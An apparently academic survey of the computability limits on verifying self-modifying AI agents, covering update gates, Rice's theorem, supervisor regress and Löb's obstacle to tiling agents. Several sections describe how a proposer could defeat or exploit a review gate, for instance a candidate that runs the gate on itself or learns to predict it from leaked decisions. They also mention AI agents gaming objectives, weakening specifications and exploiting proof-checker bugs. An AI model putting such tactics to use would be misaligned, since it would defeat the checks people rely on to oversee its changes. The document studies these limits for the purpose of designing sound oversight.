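- A program can settle some questions, which means that it always finishes with the right yes or no. "Does it halt within 1,000 steps?" is an example. Logicians write this class as Δ₁.
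- It can only confirm others. They have the form "there is a number k such that …", where a program can check each k. "Does it ever halt?" belongs here, with k as the number of steps. This class is Σ₁.
- It can only refute others. They have the form "for every k, …", as in "does it run forever?" This class is Π₁.
- For the rest, it can neither confirm every yes nor refute every no.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts this last group by adding layers of "there is" and "for every". Σ₂ questions have the form "there is a k such that for every m, …", and Π₂ questions have the form "for every k there is an m such that …". Each level corresponds to an oracle. A program with a halting oracle can confirm a Σ₂ question when the answer is yes and refute a Π₂ question when the answer is no. The questions it can settle either way make up the class Δ₂.

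An ordinary program can also approach a Δ₂ question by giving an answer and revising it until it is right and stays right, though the program doesn't signal when this has happened. For the halting question, it can answer "no" until it sees the other program halt, and "yes" from then on. The answer changes at most once, but a current "no" may still be wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be "limit computable" in this sense, because ordinary programs cannot approximate anything higher in the hierarchy.

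### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide any non-trivial property of programs' input-output behavior. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives "has at most 100 states" as an example of a property the theorem doesn't cover, because a program can check it by reading the machine's description.

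The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose program f has the property and programs that never halt lack it. To find out whether machine M halts, we can write a new program that first runs M and then behaves like f. This program has the property exactly if M halts, so checking it would settle the question. If programs that never halt have the property, the same argument applies to the property's negation.

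Rice's theorem applies to "better than the incumbent" if the score depends only on a program's behaviour and some programs beat the incumbent while others don't. In that case no computable gate can judge every candidate correctly, but the theorem does not establish how strong an oracle would be enough.

The theorem also doesn't rule out checking particular programs. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing. But proof-carrying updates can keep a system safe while it changes, though they reject safe changes that lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita does list proof-carrying code among the methods that involve a trade-off.

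### The questions in order

In this table, q is the candidate and p is the incumbent.

| Question | Level | What a program can do | What a halting oracle adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does q give the right output on one input within T steps? | Δ₁ | Settle it | Nothing |
| Does q ever halt with the right output on one input? | Σ₁ | Confirm it | Settles it |
| Does q earn more expected discounted reward than p, if both always respond and the environment is known? | Σ₁ | Confirm it | Settles it |
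| Is q right on every input, if it always halts? | Π₁ | Refute it | Settles it |
| Does q halt with the right output on one input where p does not? | Δ₂ | Neither confirm nor refute it in general | Settles it |
| Does q halt with the right output on every input? | Π₂ | Neither | Refutes it |
| Does q have a higher long-run average reward than p, if both averages settle? | Σ₂ | Neither | Confirms it |

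A test with a time limit is decidable because the gate can run the program for T steps and check the result. Without the limit, the gate can still confirm a right answer if the program produces one, but it may wait forever for a program that never halts.

By contrast, one wrong output refutes the claim that a candidate is right on every input, but no number of right outputs confirms it, even if the candidate always halts and a program can check each output. Suppose a program gives the right output on input n unless machine M halts within n steps, in which case it gives a wrong one. This program always halts, and it is right on every input exactly if M runs forever. A method that could confirm every correct program could therefore also confirm every case in which M runs forever. A proof can still establish correctness in particular cases.

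Moser and colleagues study comparisons with the incumbent using a simple score, in which a program gets 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. The candidate is better if it scores 1, which a program can confirm, and the incumbent scores 0, which a program can refute but not always confirm. The combined condition is neither Σ₁ nor Π₁, but a halting oracle settles it with two queries. The gate writes a program that runs the candidate and halts only if the output is 1, queries the oracle on whether this program halts, and does the same for the incumbent. In practice, the incumbent will often have already halted with a wrong output, and then running the candidate is enough to confirm an improvement.

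When a candidate may fail to halt, "right on every input" moves up to Π₂, because it now means that for every input, the program halts with the right output after some number of steps. A halting oracle can check one input at a time, so it can find a failure but cannot finish checking every input.

### When a program can confirm higher expected utility

Expected future utility covers everything that happens after a change. Whether this makes it harder to check than correctness on every input depends on how the agent values the future and what information the gate has about the environment.

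Suppose the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each round, discounted by a factor γ per round as in the earlier chess example. Suppose also that both versions always respond, and that a program can calculate the probability of everything the environment might do. The gate can then calculate the expected reward for the first n rounds, and all later rounds together can add at most

γⁿ/(1 − γ)

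If γ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100 points, and everything after the first 528 rounds is worth less than half a point. A candidate that leads by more than half a point after 528 rounds is therefore better overall. If the lead is smaller, the gate can calculate more rounds, and it will eventually confirm any advantage, however small.

The utility question is therefore Σ₁, while correctness on every input is Π₁. Neither level is above the other, but a gate can accept a change only once a yes answer has been confirmed. If the answer to the utility question is yes, a finite calculation can confirm it, but no amount of testing can confirm correctness on every input. This is because discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing, whereas correctness on every input depends as much on the millionth input as on the first.

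The gate still cannot settle the utility question in every case. Suppose the candidate earns the same rewards as the incumbent, plus an extra reward in round n if machine M halts at its nth step. The candidate is better if and only if M ever halts. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which requires only that a rewrite not lower expected utility, is Π₁ in this setting. A program can detect when such a rewrite is worse, but no calculation of this kind can confirm an exact tie.

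A gate that may ignore small gains avoids the problem. With γ at 0.99, it can calculate 528 rounds and accept the candidate only if the candidate leads by more than half a point out of 100. This gate always finishes, accepts only improvements, and accepts every candidate whose true advantage is more than one point. It must calculate the expected rewards exactly. Moser and colleagues list assumptions that make this possible: finitely many actions and observations, rational probabilities and rewards that a program can compute, and a cap on the agent's computation in each step. They point out that a finite number of rounds is not enough without these assumptions.

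### Unknown environments

An agent that does not know its environment has to average over the environments it might be in. The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below. Some of these environments may stop responding, and no program can always tell which.

Leike and Hutter illustrate the difficulty with an environment that offers two actions. In every later round, the first gives a reward of 1/2, while the second gives a reward of 1 if a certain search succeeds. If the search fails, the second action ends the environment. They construct a version of AIXI that gives this environment so much weight that even a nearly optimal agent must choose the right action, and its choices would then solve the halting problem.

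The table gives their upper limits on the level of choosing actions when rewards are discounted:

| Setting | Best action | Action within a fixed margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| Unknown environment, all rewards count | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Unknown environment, rewards count only if it never ends | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

Choosing the exact best action is one level harder because the agent has to recognise ties. The last row uses an older definition of value, which ignores any future in which the environment ends. Under it, an agent would give up a reward of 1 before the end of the world for a tiny reward in a world that continues but gives no further reward. It also makes being nearly optimal Π₂-hard for some versions of AIXI, so a halting oracle is not enough. A more natural definition counts all the rewards received and lowers the level by one.

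These levels apply to finding good actions, whereas a gate compares two given versions. The same methods show that, when all rewards count, a program with a halting oracle could calculate each version's value to any accuracy. It could therefore confirm that one version is strictly better, but not that the two are tied, so the gate's question is at Σ₂ or below.

Agents can still learn in unfamiliar environments. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) notes that when rewards are discounted or limited to a fixed number of steps, reinforcement learning algorithms find a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a finite amount of data and computation. The paper extends this result to other objectives whose value is almost determined by a long enough initial stretch of behaviour. AIXI's problem is harder because it covers a much larger class of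 environments and allows no chance of failure.

### Long-run averages

Some designers may want an agent to value all times equally and maximise its average reward in the long run. Its performance over any finite initial period then doesn't constrain that average. For example, an agent that solves 70% of its first million tasks and fails all the rest has a long-run average of zero.

The claim that an agent's average will stay above 70% in the long run has the Σ₂ form. It means that there is some margin and some round after which the running average always exceeds 70% by at least that margin. *Asymptotic Density and Computably Enumerable Sets* (2013) shows that no simpler form covers every case. It studies the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, which is the same as the average of an endless stream of rewards of 0 and 1. When a program generates the stream and the average settles,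 that average is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to it. But every limit-computable number from 0 to 1 is the average of some such stream, so in general no program can compute how close the running average is to its final value.

The difficulty remains even in a small, fully specified world if the agent cannot see its state. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) studies models with finitely many states, where the agent receives only partial signals about the current state. A program can calculate the best possible discounted reward to any accuracy, but no program can do this for the best long-run average, even in models where the agent receives no useful signals. They prove that strategies with finite memory come as close as desired to the best average. If the best average exceeds a given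 threshold, a program can therefore eventually confirm this by trying these strategies one after another, but it cannot always confirm that the average falls short.

### Successors that may not halt

A successor may also stall in the middle of a round, in which case we assume it earns nothing more. Simulating it gives better and better lower bounds on its value but no useful upper bound, because a program that seems stuck may still respond.

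If the incumbent always responds, the gate can still confirm that such a candidate is better, because it needs only a lower bound on the candidate's value. If the incumbent may stall, the gate also needs an upper bound on the incumbent's value, and the question becomes Σ₂. Stalling is possible when the value of keeping the incumbent includes all its later rewrites, because any of those might stall.

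A time limit on each round removes the problem, since an agent that misses the limit does nothing in that round. Schmidhuber's formula has a similar effect because it adds up reward by clock cycle, whether or not the software has finished a calculation.

### Improvements that a proof-based gate misses

For some scores, a gate that accepts only proved improvements cannot be complete, even if its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show this for their simple score:

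1. A program can list every pair of incumbent and candidate that the gate could accept, by generating all valid proofs one after another.
2. No program can list every true improvement. If the candidate is a program that outputs 1 at once, it beats exactly those incumbents that never halt with output 1, and no program can list all of those.
3. The gate accepts only true improvements, so it must miss some of them.
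4. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them to the list in step 1 and get the list that step 2 rules out. It therefore misses infinitely many.

For example, the gate misses an improvement when the incumbent searches for a contradiction in the gate's proof system, outputting 1 if it finds one, and the candidate outputs 1 immediately. If the proof system is consistent, the incumbent searches forever, so the candidate is better. But proving that the candidate is better would also prove that the system is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

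The result depends on the score. With discounted reward in a known environment, a long enough finite calculation will reveal any strict advantage, and that calculation is a proof. A gate that can check the arithmetic therefore need not miss any true improvement, although a proposer may need a very long time to find the proof. It also doesn't follow from the theorem that a real proposer would suggest the improvements a gate must miss. For a Gödel machine, the lack of a model of the environment is probably the more serious obstacle.

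### Three tests that leave two rules standing

Tests can establish correctness on every input if something else is known about the program. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* gives an example in which an agent learns a rule from a teacher and wants to know when it can stop asking. The rule looks at the last three binary digits of a whole number, which stand for 1, 2 and 4. It picks some of these digits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. There are eight such rules, and two of them are:

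| Input | Digits for 1, 2 and 4 | Rule A: digits for 1 and 2 | Rule B: digit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that asks about 3, 5 and 6 gets the same answers under both rules, so it cannot tell which one the teacher is using. The question about 6 adds no information because XORing the digits of 3 and 5 gives the digits of 6, so under each of the eight rules the answer for 6 follows from the other two. If the agent asks about 1 instead of 6, its three answers leave only one possible rule, and it can then answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

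In general, the agent can stop when the inputs it has tried generate all possible digit patterns in this way. With d digits, d well-chosen questions are enough, and no method can always succeed with fewer. The number of correct answers matters less than whether the tested inputs cover every way the remaining rules could differ.

This works because the agent has a guarantee that the rule is one of the eight. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* proves that no program can supply such a guarantee for arbitrary code. Suppose one candidate rule always outputs 0, and another outputs 1 on input n if machine M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. A complete set of tests must include an input on which the rules differ, if there is one. Running the second rule on each test would therefore reveal whether M ever halts. No program can determine this for every M, so no program can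 find a complete set of tests for every pair of rules, even if both rules always halt.

A halting oracle is enough to determine whether any two candidate rules differ on some input. If they do, an ordinary search will find such an input. If all the rules are guaranteed to differ from one another, the search always succeeds without the oracle. The oracle is needed when two rules might be different programs that behave identically, because a search for a difference between them would never end.

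The same paper also compared stopping at a low error rate with waiting for certainty, in an experiment with rules of 8, 12 or 16 digits. In one condition, 99% of the inputs came from a smaller set of common patterns and 1% from the full range. A method that stopped when fresh tests showed an error rate below 2% did so in 90.67% of 600 trials, with an average error of 0.335%. A method that waited until randomly drawn inputs had determined the whole rule stopped in only 4.83%, because the rare patterns seldom appeared. An agent given a suitable set of inputs in advance identified the rule every time, using one question per digit.

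Weaker stopping rules are riskier. When 10% of the inputs came from the full range, an agent that stopped once its predictions settled had an error rate above 2% in about a third of trials.

### What the levels say about cost

The hierarchy doesn't account for running time, so a decidable question can still take far too long to answer. The gate that calculates 528 rounds always finishes in principle, but if the environment can respond in two ways in each round, a direct calculation covers 2⁵²⁸ possible histories, or about 10¹⁵⁹. A gate that samples histories at random could detect an advantage of one point out of 100 with about 180,000 paired runs of 1,000 rounds each, by the formula in the first section with the same error rates. Its result would not be certain, and it would still depend on an accurate model of the environment.

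*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results on how much time and memory decidable checks can take. Verifying even simple properties of neural networks built from ReLU units, a common component, is NP-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. For one idealised kind of transformer, the design behind most language models, verifying simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

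A question's level applies only to a gate that must handle every program, so a question at a high level can still be easy to answer for particular programs. No program can decide whether two arbitrary programs always agree, but comparing two short lists was enough for the XOR routines in the previous section.

An agent can also improve greatly without a stronger oracle. It could store the answers to more and more questions and respond faster every day, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* points out.

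## Whether an automatic gate can be reliable without blocking improvements

A gate in regular use must reach a verdict on every proposed change, so it can't wait forever for a program to halt or a proof to be found. Moser and colleagues prove that no program that always finishes can be both sound and complete for every candidate. An automatic gate must therefore sometimes accept a change that isn't an improvement or block one that is. How much this limits real systems depends on what the gate measures and which changes the agent may propose.

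### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

The proof uses the simple score from the previous section, which is 1 for a program that outputs 1 on input 0 and 0 for any other. Suppose a gate always finishes, and let the incumbent p be a program that outputs 0. The gate then fails on the following candidate, q:

1. When q starts, it runs the gate on the question of whether q should replace p. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.
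2. If the gate's verdict is "accept", q outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", q outputs 1.
3. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, the same as p. The gate has accepted a change that is no improvement, so it is not sound.
4. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and beats p. The gate has blocked an improvement, so it is not complete.

The same problem could arise with an airline's agent. Suppose a new version contains a copy of the program that reviews updates, and runs that copy on itself. If the copy rejects it, the new version asks customers before cancelling their bookings, but if the copy approves it, the new version cancels without asking, so the review program is wrong either way.

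The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program outputs, regardless of how long the program takes, and that ranks one achievable behaviour above another.

Moser and colleagues concede that this theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific candidate that uses a given gate's verdict to make that gate fail. A proposer that learns to predict its reviewer could exploit the reviewer in a similar way.

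### Searching for a single improvement

A designer might ask for less than a correct verdict on every candidate. For example, the designer could give a search program the proposer's source code and require it only to pick one improvement from the proposer's list, if the list contains any. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the search program never has to classify every program.

Moser and colleagues prove that this fails too. They construct a proposer whose list begins with a candidate q and then repeats the incumbent p forever. Candidate q runs the searcher on this same proposer, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it picks p or reports that it found nothing, q is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has missed it.

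The theorem requires the searcher to choose from the list. In this example, a searcher that could write its own candidate would succeed immediately with a program that just outputs 1.

### Randomised, hidden and stateful gates

Adding randomness does not get a gate around the theorem. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3 on every candidate. If it always finishes, whatever the flips, it can go through only finitely many sequences of flips on a given candidate. A deterministic program can try them all, calculate the probability of acceptance and return the more likely verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the theorem rules out. A candidate can run the same calculation on itself and then behave so that the more likely verdict is wrong, which makes the gate wrong about it at least half the time.

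Wu and colleagues' statistical certificates do not contradict this result, because they limit both kinds of error only for gains above a chosen size and only for scores that the gate can observe in finite time.

If the designer hides the gate's code, the proposer cannot deliberately write q. But q still exists, so the gate is not sound and complete for every candidate. The protection also weakens with use, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from past decisions, leaked transcripts or trial submissions. Moser and colleagues therefore treat secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker.

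A gate with a memory can judge the same candidate differently at different times, but in each memory state it acts as an ordinary gate, so some candidate defeats it in that state. A single program could simulate separate proposing, reviewing and coordinating agents, so the argument also applies to a system split up this way, as long as replacing the proposer can change the system's score.

The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person. This leaves open whether human judgement is reliable enough to do better.

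### What a time limit restores

The third main theorem is positive. It gives the gate a limit of T steps for running each program, a limit of T_E steps for generating each candidate, and a maximum of B candidates. The gate then works by exhaustive simulation:

1. It runs the incumbent for at most T steps and records whether it outputs 1.
2. It runs the proposer to get the next candidate, and skips that candidate if the proposer takes more than T_E steps.
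3. It runs the candidate for at most T steps.
4. It returns the first candidate that outputs 1 in time if the incumbent did not. If none of the B candidates qualifies, it reports that it found no improvement.

With ten candidates and both limits set at a million steps, the gate simulates at most 21 million steps. It returns only improvements, and if the proposer generates all ten candidates in time, the gate finds an improvement whenever the list contains one. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts.

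Both guarantees refer to a time-limited score, in which a program gets 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The self-consulting candidate q can't run the gate in time, because the gate simulates q, and q would have to finish simulating its own run before that run ended. It reaches the limit first and scores 0, so the gate correctly rejects it. A faster way to predict the verdict would not help q, because the gate accepts any program that outputs 1 in time when the incumbent does not.

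Under the original score, which has no time limit, the gate blocks a real improvement by rejecting the same candidate, because q eventually detects that the gate rejected it and outputs 1 if it keeps running. The gate can also accept a change that is no improvement. If the incumbent outputs 1 after two million steps and a candidate outputs 1 after ten steps, the gate accepts the candidate, although both score 1 without the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that raises the time-limited score with each update but lowers the original score.

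A time limit in a test is harmless if the same limit applies in use. An airline that cuts its agent off after 30 seconds can ignore what the agent would have replied after a minute. But a change can also affect later tasks and later changes, and scoring each reply within the time limit does not measure those effects.

Moser and colleagues have published a version of their three main theorems in Lean, so a computer can check the proofs, though not whether the definitions fit real agents.

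### The argument that the barrier is structural

Gumbau Mezquita argues from results of this kind that no engineering can give a lasting safety certificate to a system that can run any program and modify itself without restriction. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem on self-modification concerns a fixed rule that turns each version of a system into the next. Under certain conditions on the rule, no program can determine for every version whether the next version has the same status, safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if the current version is known to be safe, no program can determine whether the next one will be.

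Gumbau Mezquita's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In that example, "safe" means that a program responds to every input, and the rule produces a successor that responds to no input other than 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so a program that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. No program can determine whether the current version is safe, but the conclusion takes its safety as given.

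A different example does support a limited form of the conclusion. Suppose an agent replies to every request with a stored number m. Its successor also responds to request number y, unless machine number m halts within y steps, in which case the successor hangs. If "safe" means always responding, the agent is safe whatever m is, but its successor is safe only if machine m never halts. No program can predict for every such agent whether its successor will be safe.

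Outside the theorem's conditions, a system can keep changing and still have a lasting certificate. For example, an agent could add one answer to a table every day and reply "I don't know" to any question not in the table. Its behaviour keeps changing, but a short proof shows that every version will respond. The theorem doesn't cover this agent because it assumes that the rule turns at least one safe version into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though with some loss of self-improvement.

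The argument also assumes, by definition, that a general system can modify itself without restriction. But an agent could run any program for its users and still have only limited permission to edit itself.

Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing is more useful. It shows that if a checker examines a finite, predictable set of inputs at each stage and approves any version that handles them all correctly, some sequence of versions will pass every check and misbehave on other inputs. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed test suite. Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to every checker that finishes, arguing that no program can inspect infinitely many behaviours. But a checker can also read code. Comparing the code of the two 64-input XOR routines settled all 2⁶⁴ cases without running either one.

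*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, under general conditions, such impossibility results still hold when a small margin of error is acceptable. Moser and colleagues' result on randomised gates supports this for errors in the gate's verdict. But the claim isn't true of every margin, as the previous section's gate for discounted rewards always finishes because it is allowed to ignore small gains.

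### Who checks the checker

If a second program checks the gate, something has to check that program too, and so on without end. A frequently suggested solution is a verifier that verifies itself. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) points out that an error in such a verifier could cause it to approve itself.

Gumbau Mezquita states this regress as a theorem about a stack of AI supervisors, each checking the one below. Each supervisor modifies itself and can run any program, so no algorithm can guarantee in general that a supervisor will keep supervising correctly. Adding another supervisor creates the same problem one level higher, and nothing checks the supervisor at the top.

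The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervisors should be powerful because a weaker one would have blind spots. That is a reason to give a supervisor enough computing power, but not to let it rewrite itself. A proof checker can also be much simpler than the system it checks. The regress can therefore end with a fixed checker, if people are willing to trust it.

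*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows what they would have to trust in practice. In its system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, and the designers assume that any agent may be wrong or gaming its objective. An agent might, for example, weaken a specification until it means nothing, so people review every specification. The system also has to trust the small program that checks each proof step, the compilers, and the programs that read input files and print verdicts. Its checkers may reject correct certificates, which limits what the system can certify but never makes it certify something false.

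*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) objects that this only moves the regress into the trusted software. It cites a series of flaws in Lean that the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". Lean's core checker approved invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. This is serious evidence against treating any checker as infallible, especially when the proposer is good at finding bugs, but it doesn't show that the regress is endless. The checker is a program that doesn't change itself, so people can repair it. They can also require a second, independently written checker to confirm each proof, so that an invalid proof would have to get past both. Moser and colleagues' impossibility proofs don't depend on Lean, because they are short enough to check by hand.

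### The argument for building within limits

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI system meets its specification. But they argue that designers don't have to start with an arbitrary system, because they can start with components that provably have the required property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Designers can build an unlimited number of systems this way without having to check each one.

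One design by Melo and colleagues adds a filter to any model that always finishes running. A judge program checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system instead gives a default answer that the judge accepts. An airline could use "I'll pass you to a colleague" as the default. Every answer the system gives therefore passes the judge's check, and nobody has to analyse the model. The guarantee covers only what the judge checks, and they regard defining the judge as the main difficulty. The system would also be of little use if it gave the default answer most of the time.

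The filter needs a model that always finishes. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words does, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state.

A system that always finishes and takes inputs of limited length can be checked in principle, but the check may take impossibly long. Inputs of L bits allow 2ᴸ cases, so a customer's message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, allows more than 10²⁴⁰. Melo and colleagues also describe a finite version of the regress, in which checking one computer takes a much larger computer, and checking that one takes a larger one still. This applies to exhaustive checks, but not to a checker that reads a short proof.

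Gumbau Mezquita responds to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It implies that no program can decide whether a property holds in every possible finite system, even though a program can decide it for any particular one. But a gate only has to check the next version on the hardware that will run it, so it doesn't need to cover every finite system. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a system that acts before the check is complete will run uncertified for a time. Keeping the current version in place until the check is complete avoids this and only delays the change.

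The remaining argument against a structural barrier is that a gate requiring proofs stays sound, and a stronger gate may accept some of the improvements that the first one misses. *A non-expert view on Turing machines, Proof Verifiers, and Mental reasoning* (2010) shows how to build a strictly stronger verifier from any sound verifier that checks proofs that programs halt. Each new verifier still misses some programs that halt.

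### Which restrictions restore which guarantee

Moser and colleagues' theorems are worst-case results. They rule out a gate that works for every candidate and proposer, and they leave open what a gate can guarantee when a designer restricts either. The known cases cover only part of the ground:

| Restriction | What it restores | What the gate still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Limited running time and a finite list of candidates | Soundness, and finding an improvement if the list contains one, for the time-limited score | Anything that depends on behaviour after the limit |
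| Edits only replace one XOR routine with another, and the goal is the same output with fewer operations | Soundness and completeness for that goal | Any other kind of improvement |
| New weights stay within a calculated distance of safe ones | Soundness for safety | Whether the new weights are better, or whether weights further away are safe |
| Every change comes with a proof of improvement | Soundness | True improvements that have no proof |
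| The proposer can learn nothing about the gate | Neither guarantee, but the proposer can't deliberately build the self-consulting candidate | Candidates whose value depends on whether some other program halts |

A gate that limits the distance between old and new weights still lets a system change. In Scrivens's GPT-2 test, the gate accepted about 35% of safe changes.

Isolating the proposer from the gate does not make a perfectly accurate gate possible. A proposer that knows nothing about the gate can still suggest a program that runs some machine M and then outputs 1. This program outputs 1 only if M halts, so by the argument behind Rice's theorem, no gate can judge every such candidate correctly.

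Moser and colleagues describe the general problem of matching restrictions to guarantees as open. The most promising restriction is probably a limited language for writing edits. To be useful, the language would have to allow changes like those the Darwin Gödel Machine found, such as a better file editor or several attempts at each task, and still let a gate calculate their effect on the score. No known language does this, because nobody can yet calculate from the code how a language model will use a new tool.

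Experiments could partly settle whether the worst case matters in practice. Researchers could retest a sample of accepted and rejected changes with a much larger budget and count the gate's mistakes. They could then compare proposers that see the gate's decisions with proposers that don't, to measure how much harm the feedback does. A much higher error rate with feedback would show that proposers were learning to exploit the gate. If the error rates were low and similar, the self-consulting candidate would be a minor concern for those systems, at least until their proposers became more capable.

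## Whether an agent can prove its successor trustworthy

A gate that checks a proof about one change can check the whole proof before approving the change. Approving a successor that will itself reason and act on its conclusions is harder, because the agent has to endorse those conclusions before anyone has reached them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) trace such difficulties to a real agent being part of the world it reasons about. The agent has to treat itself as one more physical object, and its model of the world has to fit inside that world.

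Suppose an airline's agent leaves every booking alone unless it has proved that cancelling would be at least as good. It is considering a new version of itself that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The agent can prove from the code that the new version will never cancel without a proof. It also needs to know that whatever the new version proves will be true. It could work through every proof the new version will ever find, but then it wouldn't need the new version.

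Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design can approve successors of the same design. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also set out the "Vingean principle", named after the writer Vernor Vinge, which requires an agent to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor under this restriction.

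### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T also proves φ. T can therefore prove that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only for statements it can prove anyway.

The argument uses a statement L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ":

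1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so T also proves "T proves L". Together these give φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
2. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combined with step 1, this gives "if T proves L, then φ".
3. That statement is equivalent to L. T has therefore proved L, and it can also prove that it has done so.
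4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption is equivalent to T being consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the obstacle for an agent with two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester, which need not be trusted, proposes an action and a proof in T that the action is at least as good as a fallback. The verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise.

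Let φ(o, a) mean that after observation o, action a is at least as good as the fallback. When the agent considers a successor built in the same way, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that for every o, the successor will either take the fallback or take an action a for which T proves φ(o, a).
2. To conclude that the successor will never do worse than the fallback, the agent needs "if T proves φ(o, a), then φ(o, a)" for every o and a.
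3. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves φ(o, a) for every o and a. The airline's agent would have to prove that cancelling any booking is at least as good as leaving it alone.
4. If T proves only true statements, it cannot prove that, so the agent cannot approve its successor by this argument.

The obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent. People who trust ZFC can see that the copy is safe, but the agent cannot prove this using ZFC alone.

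### The procrastination paradox

A designer might add an axiom to the agent's proof system saying that everything the system proves, including with this axiom, is true. By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove every statement, including false ones.

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button pressed but does not care when. In each round it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice with the same code. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

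If the agent reasons in ZFC with no extra axiom, it cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle therefore prevents a real mistake, though it also blocks harmless rewrites. A good repair must let an agent approve successors without giving it a reason to delay forever.

### A chain of weaker systems

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way. Logicians can define levels beyond all the finite ones, but every descending sequence of levels still ends after finitely many steps.

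Each step down also loses some theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, can prove for any particular height that the player always beats hydras of that height. It cannot prove this for all heights at once, but adding one level of trust in its theorems is enough to prove it.

The countdown need not be a practical problem, because an agent could start at level 10¹⁰⁰ and never run out of levels. In the button example, however, a high starting level allows a long delay. At any level above zero, the agent can prove that its successor will either press the button or have a sound reason to wait, so only the agent at T₀ must press it. Discounting later rewards removes this reason to wait, because waiting then makes the reward less valuable. For an agent that discounts the future, a long countdown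 seems workable, although no agent in the chain can approve a successor whose proof system is as strong as its own. Fallenstein and Soares consider the countdown unsatisfactory but possibly a guide to something better.

### Repairs that keep proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered two constructions in which the chain never ends and no agent's proving power falls below a fixed minimum. In one, the systems are numbered upward, and each has axioms stating that the next system's theorems are true. Without further limits this fails, because the first system can turn its own proofs into proofs in the second by renumbering them, and so prove that its own theorems are true.

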